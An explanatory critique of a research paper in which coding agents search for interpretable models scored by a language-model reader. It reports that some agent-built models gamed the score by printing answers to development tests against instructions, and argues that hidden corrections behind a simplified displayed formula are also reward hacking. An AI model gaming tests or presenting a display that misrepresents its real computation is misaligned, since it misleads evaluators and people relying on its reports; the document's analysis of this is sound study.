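Studies with people are too slow to repeat for every model in a search that tries hundreds. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model as the reader. Its stated aim is to design models that AI agents can interpret, because agents now do much of the work of data analysis.

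In the search, a coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, writes a program for a new type of model. The program must fit data, make predictions and print a description of the fitted model. The agent receives two scores, records them with the idea, edits the program and tries again. This process is only loosely evolutionary, because it has no fixed population or crossover. Nine runs produced 467 working models.

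The first score measures how well a model predicts. Singh and colleagues fit every model to 65 datasets, rank the models by error on each dataset, and average each model's ranks on a scale from 0 (best) to 1.

The second score is the share of comprehension tests that a language model passes after reading only the printed description. In one test, the data follow y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and the fitted model prints y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. The language model must give the prediction when x₀ = 2 and the other inputs are 0, which is 5.97. In other tests, it must identify which feature matters most, how the prediction changes when an input rises, or which input would produce a given output. The agent worked with 43 tests, and the researchers kept 157 others for a final check. The language model was usually GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

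Singh and colleagues highlight ten of the resulting models. The last column but one gives the share of the 157 held-out tests passed.

| Model | Prediction rank | Tests passed | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 71% | Displays a linear formula and adds a hidden correction |
| DistilledTreeBlendAtlas | 0.25 | 71% | Linear model trained to imitate tree ensembles, with blending |
| DualPathSparseSymbolic | 0.29 | 71% | Displays a short formula; a blend of other models makes batch predictions |
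| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 68% | Displays an additive model and adds a hidden random forest |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 80% | Displays a short formula; a tree ensemble makes batch predictions |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 76% | Short formula built one term at a time |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 78% | Additive model made of straight segments |
| WinsorizedSparseOLS | 0.58 | 73% | Linear model with eight features, after trimming extreme values |
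| TinyDTDepth2 | 0.59 | 71% | Decision tree with four leaves |
| SmartAdditive | 0.62 | 73% | Additive model that displays nearly straight curves as lines |

The best existing predictor, TabPFN, had a rank of 0.16 but passed only 17% of the tests, compared with 69% for ordinary linear regression. HingeEBM therefore seems to predict almost as well as TabPFN and to be as easy to read as a four-leaf tree.

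The models also helped AI agents with realistic work. Singh and colleagues gave ten of them to four agents answering research questions on 13 datasets, and GPT-4o graded the results against experts' analyses. Average grades rose by 8% for the strongest agent and by 73% for the weakest. Pointing the agents to existing packages of interpretable models made little difference. This is good evidence that the printed descriptions help agents, but Singh and colleagues say it's unclear how well their tests measure interpretability for people.

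### When the displayed formula isn't the model

HingeEBM starts with a formula made of straight segments. Suppose a lender fits one to predict risk from debt d, in thousands of dollars:

risk = 0.1d + 0.4 × max(0, d − 20)

The second term is zero until debt reaches $20,000 and then starts to rise. To produce a simpler display, HingeEBM treats the term as if it always applied, which gives

risk = 0.5d − 8

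For an applicant with $30,000 of debt, both formulas give 7. For one with $10,000, the original gives 1 and the display gives −3. HingeEBM may also fit an opaque model to the remaining errors and add its output to the prediction without displaying it. If this correction is +2 for the second applicant, the full model predicts 3, but someone reading the display would calculate −3.

The same thing happens in an example from the paper. The data follow 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ plus a third effect, which has a slope of 1.5 when x₂ is positive and 0.3 when it is negative. HingeEBM displays

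y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

When x₀ is 1, x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −2, this formula gives −1.22, but the true value is 1.4. Singh and colleagues write that the hidden part captures the change in slope, so the model's own prediction should be close to 1.4. The displayed slope is the slope for positive values of x₂, which is five times the slope for negative values, but they describe it as roughly the average effect of x₂.

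One likely reason HingeEBM passes 71% of the tests is that many of them use data that follow a straight line. It adds its correction only if there is enough error left to explain, so on those tests the display may show nearly the whole model. On real data, the correction can be much larger. The comparison with the four-leaf tree is also less clear than the equal scores suggest. Some tests check answers against the true pattern in the data instead of the fitted model, so the tree can fail them because it fits badly, even though its display is complete.

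Scores also depend on which model is the reader. HingeEBM's score fell to 50% when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o. Singh and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 often correctly declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. When they repeated the search with GPT-5.4 as the reader, the improvement over existing models was small. One of the best new models passed 73% of the tests, while linear regression passed 69% and predicted about equally well.

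Singh and colleagues treat the split between display and prediction as a successful design pattern. They report that eight of the ten models optimise the display separately from the predictor, and that the agents discovered hidden corrections independently in several runs. They discuss reward hacking as a different problem, in which a model raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Some models printed answers to the 43 development tests in their descriptions, even though the instructions forbade it. The held-out tests exposed this, because those models did much worse on new questions.

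Hidden corrections should also be treated as a form of reward hacking, at least if the goal is a model that people can understand by reading it. The prediction score measures the full model and the comprehension score measures the display, so two high scores don't mean that a single readable model achieved both. Of the five best predictors in the table, at least four display something other than the model that makes their predictions. Two of those use the undisplayed model for "batch" predictions, so they may apply the short formula when asked about one case at a time. If they do, even a test that checks answers against the model's real predictions could miss the difference.

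Like the auditor's tree, HingeEBM's display is a surrogate, and its fidelity is easy to measure. A program could calculate the displayed formula's output for every record in the 65 datasets and compare it with the model's prediction. The search could then reject models when the two differ too much, or rank models by how accurately their displayed formulas predict. Under the second rule, a hidden correction would no longer improve the prediction score, so the agent would have to find a formula that predicts well by itself.
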